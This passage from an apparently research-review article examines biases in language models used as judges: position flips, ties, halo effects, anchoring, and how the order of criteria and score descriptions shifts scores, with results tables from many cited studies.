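| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 18.1 |
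| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 30.9 | 13.0 |

Under forced choice, asking about individual criteria instead of overall preference raised the flip rate in seven of the eight combinations. A likely reason is that two summaries can differ in overall quality but be equally fluent, so a judge forced to choose on fluency has to pick a winner even when they are tied. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate reached 82.2%. A judge choosing at random would flip on only 50% of pairs, so GPT-4o-mini was mostly choosing by position.

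Allowing ties alone lowered disagreement on the criteria in six of the eight combinations, and the written analysis alone lowered it in five. Using both gave the lowest disagreement every time, 44% to 65% below forced choice on the criteria.

That reduction starts from a high baseline. Compared with plain forced choice on overall preference, the two remedies together still lowered disagreement in seven combinations, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. Each pair contributes one overall verdict but four verdicts on criteria, some of them easy ties, so the comparison doesn't measure how much steadier an overall verdict built from the criteria would be.

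### Where the analysis is written

Writing the analyses beforehand seems to work better than asking for an explanation during the comparison. *EigenBench* tested both approaches under forced choice with five small models. Flips fell for all five when the judge first analysed each response separately, for example from 27% to 15% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and from 45% to 27% for GPT-4.1 nano. In tests of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues found that leaving out written reasoning reduced the most extreme cases of position bias but did not always reduce the average bias.

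In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the idea against human labels. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response is superficially appealing, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 68.0%. It rose to 78.1% when the model analysed each response separately before comparing them, and fell to 63.0% when the model explained its reasoning during the comparison. The researchers read 100 of these explanations that ended in a wrong verdict and found that 64 correctly described the worse response's weaknesses.

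Separate analysis did not improve accuracy on MT-Bench, whose pairs are more ordinary. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, and GPT-4o's stayed at about 69%. The evidence suggests that separate analysis reduces flips and helps judges resist superficial appeal, but not that it improves accuracy in general.

### Which criteria flip most

With both remedies applied, verdicts on informativeness were the least stable. The table gives medians over the eight combinations, in percent. The last column includes only pairs on which the judge named a winner in both orders.

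| Criterion | Total order disagreement | Consistent winner | Stable tie | Flips among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 42.7 | 47.0 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| Factual consistency | 15.3 | 15.0 | 71.5 | 12.9 |
| Coherence | 10.3 | 11.1 | 77.1 | 2.8 |
| Fluency | 4.0 | 6.0 | 87.4 | 1.1 |

Much of the difference comes from ties. In both orders, the judges called most pairs tied on fluency, which leaves few pairs on which their verdicts could differ. On informativeness, they usually picked a winner, and they picked the same one in both orders more often than on any other criterion.

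Among decided pairs, informativeness had the highest flip rate in only five of the eight combinations. GPT-5-mini flipped more often on factual consistency than on informativeness in both layouts. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 75% of the fluency comparisons it decided and 39% of the informativeness comparisons.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, found almost no difference between criteria in translation. Seven judges compared English-to-Chinese translations on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, using a separate call for each criterion. The prompt asked for a written analysis and allowed ties. Swapping the order of the translations changed 34% of verdicts on faithfulness, 33% on fluency and 34% on style, averaged over the judges.

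These judges rarely declared ties on fluency (1% to 12% of verdicts) or style (0% to 5%), although people called 38% of pairs a tie on fluency and 70% on style. Judges therefore do not handle fluency reliably everywhere, and the low disagreement on it in the summary study probably depends on how readily the judges declared ties. That readiness may depend on the texts, since four strong models wrote the summaries, whereas the six translation systems varied widely in quality.

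### When differences are hard to see

Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when a judge struggles to see a difference in quality. Informativeness would be affected most because the judge must work out which important facts each summary kept. This explanation fits the model of a flip.

Their own check gives the idea little support. They measured the similarity of the summaries in each pair using numerical representations of their meaning, and it averaged 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that did not. The researchers take this to mean that nearly all the pairs were too similar for the judges to tell apart. However, two nearly identical summaries can still differ in quality, for example if one gets a key number wrong.

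Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided the circularity in Shi and colleagues' estimate of quality by using human ratings to measure the gap between two texts. In one of their two datasets, judges compared school texts that teachers had rated for how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the quarter furthest apart. All six judges showed the same pattern on both datasets.

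*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini scored two responses separately, the scores differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. Many questions with almost no difference in score had high flip rates when the model had to choose between the responses. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that judges were not consistently steadier on pairs where all three annotators agreed than on pairs where only two did. But the pairs with full agreement include unanimous ties, so agreement is a poor measure of the quality gap between responses.

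If flips mostly affect close pairs, they do less damage to a ranking of many texts than to a single choice. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated nearly the same with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

### What ties cost

Much of the combined remedy's stability comes from judges naming fewer winners. Across the eight combinations, 51% to 67% of comparisons on a criterion ended in a stable tie, and only 9% to 29% had a consistent winner. With the analysis but no tie option, 37% to 73% had a consistent winner.

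For GPT-OSS-120b with the article first, adding ties to the written analysis cut flips from 40.9% to 2.8% of comparisons, but it also cut consistent winners from 59.1% to 25.0%. Ties removed a larger share of the unstable verdicts than of the stable ones, and of the pairs still decided in both orders, only 10% flipped. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, 51% of the pairs still decided in both orders flipped, so its remaining verdicts were no more consistent than coin tosses.

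Without human labels, we can't tell whether the lost winners reflected real differences. The translation study, which had human labels, shows that two judges can have similar consistency and overall accuracy but make opposite errors. On faithfulness, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent 72.0% and 73.5% of the time, and their accuracy over all pairs was 49% and 50%. But Gemini often missed differences that people saw, while DeepSeek-R1 often picked a winner where people saw a tie. Gemini declared a tie in 65% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 in 16%, while people called 35% of pairs a tie. Where people preferred one translation, Gemini agreed with them 35% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 65%. Where people saw a tie, Gemini agreed 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 22%.

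Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, separated justified ties from harmful ones. They built pairs of responses that gave the same correct answer, but one left out a necessary step of the supporting evidence and displayed more citations. Two annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 of 100 pairs. When the prompt put correctness first and told judges to ignore citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete response 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties for equally correct answers, three commercial judges picked the complete response only 2% to 15% of the time.

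In a second set of 100 pairs, the responses differed only in specificity. People considered most of these pairs ties, and the judges declared ties on 96% to 100% of them, which looks like good judgment.

A two-step method recovered the real differences. The judge first rewrote each response as a structured record of its answer, evidence and omissions, and then compared the records. With this method, the three commercial judges picked the complete response in 97% to 100% of comparisons, but used about four times as many tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that part of the judging may already happen in the first step, because the record lists missing evidence.

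Ties do the most harm when someone has to choose one response. Landesberg compared scoring responses separately with comparing them directly on 7,000 pairs. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison produced ties on 3.9% and raised the chance of choosing the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. The judge could therefore detect differences between many responses that it had scored equally.

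When a judge gives a verdict on each criterion, a match can still be decided despite a tie on one of them. In Guan and Du's tournaments, a judge with no preference on its aspect added no vote, and the other aspects decided the match. When swapping the order of the solutions led to contradictory verdicts, the judge's vote went to a solution picked at random. This adds noise, which counting the contradiction as a tie would avoid.

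To test whether a judge's ties are correct, researchers need human labels that allow ties. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced-choice labels cannot reveal how many pairs are ties. For example, if people choose response A in 60% of forced choices, it could be that 60% of the pairs favour A and none are ties, or that 20% favour A and 80% are ties that people split evenly (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6). In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), where people could choose ties, they did so most often between closely matched models, as we would expect.

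## Does the judgment on one criterion influence the judgments on the others?

A judge that finds a travel plan inaccurate may also mark it down on completeness and clarity, even if it is complete and clear. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A rater's general impression, or view of one quality, pulls the scores on other qualities in the same direction. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that superiors' ratings of army officers on physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. In a 1981 review, William Cooper distinguished "true halo", where good qualities really occur together, from "illusory halo", which comes from the rater. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite both works to explain why they have language models judge one criterion at a time.

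### Real correlation and halo

A judge's scores on different criteria can be highly correlated without being wrong, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. For example, a writer who checks a museum's opening times has probably checked the trains too, so accuracy and completeness will correlate across travel plans even under a perfect judge.

Comparing the correlation between a judge's scores on two criteria with the correlation in human scores is of limited help in detecting a halo effect, because random errors lower both correlations. Suppose true accuracy and true completeness each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.4. A judge's score on each criterion is the true quality plus a general impression, the halo, that is the same for both criteria. If the halo varies independently of true quality, with a variance of 0.5, the scores correlate at (0.4 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.60.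 Adding a separate random error with a variance of 0.5 to each score lowers the correlation to 0.9/2 = 0.45, close to the true value, although the halo is as strong as before. Random errors in human scores lower their correlation in the same way, which can make a judge look worse than it is.

One way to test for this influence is to change a single quality of a text and see whether the scores on the others change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the judged quality the same, and must change it when an edit alters that quality.

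A statistical alternative is to estimate the true quality of each text, subtract the scores it predicts from the judge's scores, and check whether the remaining errors correlate across criteria. In the example, those errors correlate at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50, whereas without halo they would correlate at zero. The method's weakness is that the estimate of true quality has to come from somebody's scores.

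### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, used the first approach. They took 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) and made 18 damaged copies of each. Each kind of damage targeted one quality, for example by adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. GPT-4 wrote 14 of the copies, guided by handwritten examples, and simple rules produced the other four. Forty annotators compared a sample of damaged texts with the originals to check which qualities had become worse.

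The judge scored one text on one criterion per call, from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged ten replies. The originals scored around 5, so scores could drop by at most about four points. The table shows the average drops for GPT-3.5.

| Damage | Fall on the targeted quality | Falls on qualities that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction: 3.68 | Coherence 2.91, grammar 2.78, simplicity 2.54 |
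| Spelling mistakes | Grammar: 3.65 | Simplicity 1.30, non-contradiction 1.22, coherence 1.16 |
| An unsupported extra sentence | No unsupported content: 1.01 | Simplicity 0.17, grammar 0.04, coherence 0.00 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence: 0.15 | Grammar 0.17, simplicity 0.06 |

Adding a conflicting fact to a text lowered its grammar score by nearly three points, although its grammar was intact. Other kinds of damage had much less effect on the criteria they didn't target. The small drops in the last row don't show that the judge kept the criteria separate, because damaging coherence barely lowered the coherence score either.

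GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Both models were November 2023 versions, so these effects may differ in size for current judges.

The judges seem to fall back on a general assessment in which grammar errors and contradictions weigh heavily. They remained oversensitive to both when the researchers left the criterion blank, and an explicit instruction to consider only the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Unclear definitions don't explain these results, and other criteria in the prompt can't either, because each call contained only one.

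### An earlier score in the same reply

When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, the scores it has already written may also influence the later ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, using SummEval, a dataset of expert ratings for 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. GPT-4 read one summary at a time and, in a single reply, scored it from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores.

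Stureborg and colleagues interpret the difference as anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. Part of the gap may instead arise because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 on consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The experiment also had no version with separate calls, so it can't distinguish the influence of the written coherence score from that of a general impression that would have shaped both scores anyway. Hu and colleagues found that on SummEval, GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly across criteria than people's did, even when each call covered only one criterion. High correlations can therefore arise without anchoring, though anchoring may add to them.

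A second experiment varied the position of coherence in the list. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. The decline is small and not quite steady, but it is in the direction we would expect if earlier scores distort later ones.

A test in which GPT-3.5 rated summaries without seeing the news articles suggests that a judge can score a criterion without assessing it. Judging whether a summary selects the relevant content requires reading the article, but GPT-3.5's relevance scores still correlated with the experts' at 0.183, compared with 0.330 when it had the article. It presumably relied on other signs of quality that correlate with relevance.

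Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used random earlier scores, so the quality of the text could not explain a link between the earlier score and the judge's own. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave a "prior score" drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the judges gave lower scores on average than when the prompt left out both details. The drop was 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

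In a closer look at a few models and tasks, adding the information that included the random number markedly shifted the probabilities of the scores, but changing the number within the tested range had comparatively little further effect. The judges may have reacted to being told that an earlier version had failed, rather than moving towards a particular value. The number was also an overall score for the same text, so the experiment supports the general idea of anchoring but does not show that a score on one criterion anchors the next.

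### Twelve judges and 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of essay scoring, is the largest statistical study of halo in language-model judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Portuguese essays that students had written to practise for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The judges received one essay at a time and scored all five competencies, each from 0 to 200, in a single reply. Each judge scored every essay three times.

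The audit calculates residual halo as follows:

1. It fits one statistical model, a many-facet Rasch model, to all the scores. Let P(k) be the probability that a judge gives an essay score category k on a competency. The model is

   log(P(k)/P(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

   where θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the repetition and τ(k) the difficulty of reaching category k.
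2. It subtracts the score the model expects from the score the judge gave, and standardises the difference. The result is a residual.
3. For each judge, it correlates the residuals on every pair of competencies across the essays, and averages the ten correlations.

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on one competency and 80 on another, and the judge gives 160 and 120. Both residuals are positive. A judge whose residuals tend to rise and fall together from essay to essay has a high residual halo.

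The measure averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The judges' raw scores on different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, so the overall quality of the essays accounts for a good part of that correlation. All six Claude models had values between 0.15 and 0.22. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest value but tied for the smallest error on the total score. A judge can apparently score the total about as accurately as other judges while giving a student a less informative profile of strengths and weaknesses.

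Residual halo can reflect real features of the essays as well as the judge's error. The statistical model gives each essay a single level of quality, but an essay can be stronger in some competencies than in others. If two competencies both depend on command of grammar, a grammatical essay with a weak argument will score above expectation on both, and the residuals will correlate even if the judge scored both accurately.

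An unplanned follow-up test gives more direct evidence that the judgment on one criterion influences the others. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Since the essays were the same, real correlation between the competencies can't explain the change. About half of the measured halo seems to depend on scoring the competencies in a joint call. The half that remained with separate calls could come from real correlation or from the kind of general assessment that Hu and colleagues found.

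### The comparison with human raters

The audit's preregistered hypothesis was that judges show more halo than trained people. The human baseline came from two sets of English school essays, each marked by two trained raters on several traits. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set and 0.26 for those of the other, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges averaged 0.264, which is 0.116 above the pooled human value and just over the required margin of 0.10. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays on a different rubric, so differences in the essays and competencies could explain the gap.

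Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges mark the same English essays as the people, on the same traits. With one model per set fitted to all the raters together, the result of the comparison reversed.

| English essays | Judges' median halo | Judges' range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli treats the matched comparison as replacing the first comparison, but considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched test with a preregistered plan. The matched comparison was made only after the first result was known, and might not have been made if that result had gone the other way.

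The human raters' figures give another reason not to conclude that judges are better than people. They rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36 when the judges were added to the statistical model, although the human scores had not changed. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. When the model includes only two people, an impression they share counts as quality. Once eleven judges are added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges, so an impression common to them counts as quality and is left out of their figures. If the people disagree with the judges about an essay as a whole, that difference is counted as human halo.

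Judges also tend to share mistakes on essays. Rao and Callison-Burch found that four models grading essays by learners of English agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.38) about twice as well as with human labels (0.18). The audit therefore gives no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, and its matched comparison can't establish that they show less.

Researchers can avoid having to estimate a text's quality by damaging it deliberately, and people did well on such a test. When Hu and colleagues gave annotators detailed definitions, the most common human answer matched the expected effect in 94.4% of combinations of damage and criterion. That figure somewhat overstates people's ability, because each answer pooled 16 annotations and the annotators saw the damaged and original texts side by side. GPT-3.5 saw one text at a time, so its results are not directly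 comparable.

### When the judge compares two responses

The evidence so far comes from judges scoring one text at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the halo effect would lead the judge to pick the same winner on every criterion, even when each response is better on some of them.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for this influence using pairs of responses to requests that combine text and images. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time. In 315 of the final 425 pairs, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. The researchers then asked 25 models to pick the better response on each criterion, with a separate call for each criterion.

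Trade-off sensitivity is the share of these 315 pairs on which the judge also picked different winners on different criteria. On open-ended requests such as image descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 66.5%, but it still named the same winner on every criterion in about a third of the pairs. UnifiedReward-7B, a small model trained as a judge, did so in more than four-fifths. On reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored highest, at 84.4%.

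Random verdicts score well on this measure, which makes the open-ended results look worse. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three criteria would split its verdicts 75% of the time, and the pairs had about three criteria each. The judges' verdicts therefore matched across criteria more often than independent guesses would. A stricter measure is how often a judge gets both criteria right when people disagreed on the two. Coin tosses would do so 25% of the time, while the best judges did so 44.9% of the time on open-ended requests and 65.8% on reasoning problems.

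A halo effect is only one possible reason for a judge to name the same winner on every criterion. A judge that favours the first position will also do so if the responses appear in the same order each time. The pairs were natural, so nobody controlled which qualities differed. The researchers also mostly kept pairs on which people preferred different responses for different criteria, so people were bound to appear to judge the criteria separately.

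People's preferences on different criteria also tend to match in less selected pairs. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared computer-generated survey articles on their outline, content and references. An expert who preferred one article's outline also preferred its content 69.4% of the time. The figure was 58.3% for outline and references, and 55.6% for content and references. Like a model judge's figures, these can't distinguish a halo effect from real differences in quality.

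A judge's general preference may also override the stated criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on pairs where different criteria favour different responses. The models could follow a criterion that favoured either response, but were consistently less accurate when it favoured the one most people would reject. The researchers suggest that the models learned the majority's preferences in training. As in *Multi-Crit*, the judge leaned towards the response it would probably have preferred without a criterion.

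Researchers disagree about whether comparing two responses limits the halo effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) argues that it does, because a judge that must say which response is more accurate and which is clearer has to consider each trade-off. When the judge scores a response alone, one appealing stylistic feature can raise all five scores. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the halo effect directly.

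Experiments that change one feature give some reason for doubt. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) altered features such as loudness in speech recordings and found that the changes affected choices between two clips more consistently than scores for single clips. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one judge, UniSRM, barely changed its scores, but its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 means no preference. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote responses to change their tone but not their facts, and these rewrites also reversed far more pairwise preferences than separate scores.

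Direct comparison can thus give an irrelevant feature more weight, but an effect on one preference doesn't show that the feature affects the verdicts on several criteria. To test that, a researcher needs the judge's verdict on each criterion before and after changing the feature. With the two Lisbon plans, the researcher could correct only the day of the museum visit in the long plan. The accuracy verdict may then change, but the verdicts on completeness and brevity should not, whichever plan comes first.

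## Does the order in which the criteria are listed change the scores?

If a judge's earlier scores can influence its later ones, moving a criterion up or down the list should change that criterion's score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found such changes for nearly every judge and criterion they tested. They used six open-weight judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The judges scored 96 stories from HANNA, a story-writing dataset, on six criteria (coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity), and 400 summaries from SummEval on four.

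Each prompt contained one text and a list of criteria with short descriptions. The instructions were to evaluate the criteria in the order given and reply with only a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for each.

### Rotating the list

Six criteria have 720 possible orders, so Xu and colleagues used a small balanced set. They start with one list and repeatedly move its first criterion to the end, until every criterion has come first once. Then they do the same with the list reversed. For the three criteria in the Lisbon example, this gives six orders:

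| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accuracy | completeness | brevity |
| 2 | completeness | brevity | accuracy |
| 3 | brevity | accuracy | completeness |
| 4 | brevity | completeness | accuracy |
| 5 | completeness | accuracy | brevity |
| 6 | accuracy | brevity | completeness |

Each criterion appears twice in each place. In general, n criteria need 2n orders, which makes 12 for HANNA and 8 for SummEval.

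With more than three criteria, the set of orders puts each criterion in every place equally often but doesn't balance which criteria come just before it. On HANNA, a criterion in second place always follows one of the same two criteria, although any of the other five could precede it. If its score differs in second place, the cause may therefore be the place itself or the influence of those two criteria.

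For each judge and criterion, the researchers then ran a Friedman test, which ranks the places by score separately for each text. If the long plan gets 5 on completeness when completeness comes first, 4 when second and 3 when third, the ranks are 3, 2 and 1. If place had no effect, each place would average a rank of about 2 over many plans. Ranking within each text prevents differences in quality between texts from affecting the result.

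Of the 60 tests (six judges and ten criteria), 58 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. To measure the size of the effect, Xu and colleagues subtracted each criterion's average score in its lowest-scoring position from its average in its highest-scoring position. Averaged over the criteria, this gap ranged from 0.21 points for Gemma-3-12B to 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B, both on SummEval. The largest gap for a single criterion was 0.80 points. Two orders picked at random would usually differ by less, since the gap compares the extremes.

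The effect of a criterion's position varied between judges. Qwen3.5-9B scored engagement 0.52 points above its overall average when it was listed first and 0.25 below when it was listed fourth, but no position raised or lowered scores for every judge.

The judges read and scored the criteria in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the reading order or the scoring order caused the effect. A researcher could separate the two by listing the criteria in one order and requesting the scores in another. The judges also wrote no analysis, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode turned off. Judges that examine each criterion before scoring might be less affected by order.

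### Commercial models

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. Each model scored one description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as team, financials and viability. It did this 30 times with the criteria in one order and 30 times in another.

The new order significantly changed the scores on all ten criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on five for GPT-5 and on four for GPT-5-mini. The researchers measured each change by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the scores must move to turn one set into the other. Averaged over the ten criteria, this distance was about 7 points for each GPT-4o model and about 2 for each GPT-5 model. The newer models' scores therefore changed much less with the order here, but the test used only one text and two orders,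 so we can't tell how far this generalises.

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, reports that the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when judges evaluated it last than when they evaluated it earlier. For an average score of 4, that would be 0.14 points. The project tested about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Padolsey gives no sample size for this result. The figure also combines several models, so shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out.

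### Averaging over several orders

The obvious remedy is to score each text with the criteria in several orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared the balanced set of orders, random orders, and one fixed order repeated, using the same number of calls for each. They measured agreement as the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, averaged over the criteria.

| Judge | HANNA: average gap | HANNA: correlation, fixed → balanced | SummEval: average gap | SummEval: correlation, fixed → balanced |
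|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.201 → 0.290 | 0.23 | 0.399 → 0.433 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.300 → 0.323 | 0.30 | 0.400 → 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.244 → 0.263 | 0.53 | 0.423 → 0.444 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.330 → 0.337 | 0.39 | 0.445 → 0.451 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.338 → 0.381 | 0.21 | 0.455 → 0.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.347 → 0.354 | 0.43 | 0.483 → 0.507 |

The balanced orders gave a higher correlation in all twelve cases, but the improvement was statistically significant in only six. Random orders gave correlations within 0.02 of those from the balanced orders in every case. Someone who wants better agreement with people can therefore shuffle the list instead of working out a balanced set.

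The judges whose scores changed most with the order of the criteria did not gain the most from averaging across orders. On SummEval, the two judges whose scores changed least, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B, gained the most. One reason may be that correlation ignores a constant offset, so averaging cannot improve it when a new order shifts every text's score equally.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), in which models rate selections of story constraints, randomises the order of its four criteria and records the order used in each run. Camuffo and colleagues recommend either randomising the order across repeated calls or including each criterion's position as a factor in the analysis.

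### The order of the score descriptions

Order can matter even when a prompt has only one criterion, because many prompts list what each score from 1 to 5 means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering these descriptions can change the scores, and recommends listing them from highest to lowest. Xu and colleagues studied this effect in a separate experiment on single answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, as well as the stories and summaries. The judge scored one criterion per call and wrote feedback before scoring it.

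The same rotation produced ten balanced orders of the five descriptions. Each description appeared equally often in every place, so a judge that ignored the order would choose the description in each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for every place. Because judges can have opposite biases, no single order is likely to suit them all.

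To separate the effect of place from the content of the text, the researchers fitted a model in which the appeal of a description is

γ + β + α

where γ is how well the description fits the text, β is the judge's general leaning towards that score, and α is the pull of its place in the list. The judge is more likely to choose descriptions with greater appeal, which the model measures in log-odds. The standard deviation of α across places was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. For Gemma, moving a description to a place with a pull one standard deviation stronger roughly doubles its odds against any other description (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

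Changes to the prompt only partly reduced the average spread of α, which was 0.377 without them. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the spread almost unchanged at 0.373, asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 0.347, and giving two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 0.249. More reasoning effort did not reliably help the GPT-OSS models.

Telling a judge to avoid position bias can make the bias worse. In the Collective Intelligence Project's pairwise tests, eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time overall. With responses labeled (A) and (B), the instruction to avoid bias increased the preference for the second response by more than five percentage points. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by four to seven points but often did not remove it.

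In the experiment on score descriptions, averaging over ten balanced orders raised the correlation above that of a single reading in one fixed order. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of that gain and five achieved 87%, while averaging ten readings in the same fixed order achieved only 8%. Three to five orders may also be enough for lists of criteria, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

The 8% figure also complicates the case for averaging. The judges ran at temperature zero, which makes the model choose its most likely word each time, so repeated calls gave nearly identical whole-number scores. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which can separate texts that had tied. Some of the gain may come from these finer scores rather than from removing the bias. The same doubt applies to the experiment on criteria, where the fixed order also served as the baseline.

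### Comparing two responses by their scores

Xu and colleagues also tested whether reordering the score descriptions changes which response ranks first. For each request, they ranked four responses by their scores under one fixed order and again by their average scores over the balanced orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and dataset. Their discussion attributes this result to the order of the criteria, but they report no such figure for reordering the criteria themselves.

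Even GPT-OSS-120B, which barely favoured any position overall, changed its top response on 21% to 38% of requests. Xu and colleagues point out that a ranking depends on how much individual texts' scores vary, as well as on the average bias. Ties may also contribute. If two responses both score 4 under the fixed order but average 4.1 and 3.9 over ten orders, the top response can change without the judge reversing a preference.

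A simple model shows when an order effect matters for such comparisons. Write the score of a text on one criterion as

score = q + m + u

Here q is the text's average score over all orders, m is the shift that a given order causes on average across texts, and u is any further shift specific to this text. When the judge scores responses A and B under the same order, m cancels:

score(A) − score(B) = q(A) − q(B) + u(A) − u(B)

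The gaps of 0.21 to 0.80 points for criterion order are differences in m, so they measure how far the scores of all the texts move together. They don't measure how often reordering the criteria changes which of two responses scores higher. That depends on u, and the gains in correlation are only indirect evidence about u.

Rounding makes the cancellation imperfect. Suppose the judge's underlying completeness scores for the two Lisbon plans are 3.7 and 3.4, which round to 4 and 3. If a different order of criteria lowers both scores by 0.3, they become 3.4 and 3.1, which both round to 3. A uniform shift can therefore create or break a tie, but it can't reverse a preference.

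If the judge sees the criteria in a different order for each of two responses, the effect of order no longer cancels when their scores are compared. Suppose a short plan and a long plan both deserve a 4 on completeness, and the judge adds 0.5 when completeness comes first and subtracts 0.3 when it comes last. A program that shuffles the criteria for every call might put completeness first for the short plan and last for the long one, which would give the short plan a 0.8-point lead because of order alone. A safer method is to draw a few random orders and use the same ones for both responses.

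A shift in m also matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If a plan needs a 4 on completeness to pass, listing completeness in a less favourable position could make the plan fail. The shift matters too when someone compares one plan's scores across criteria, for example to decide whether to improve its completeness or its clarity first.

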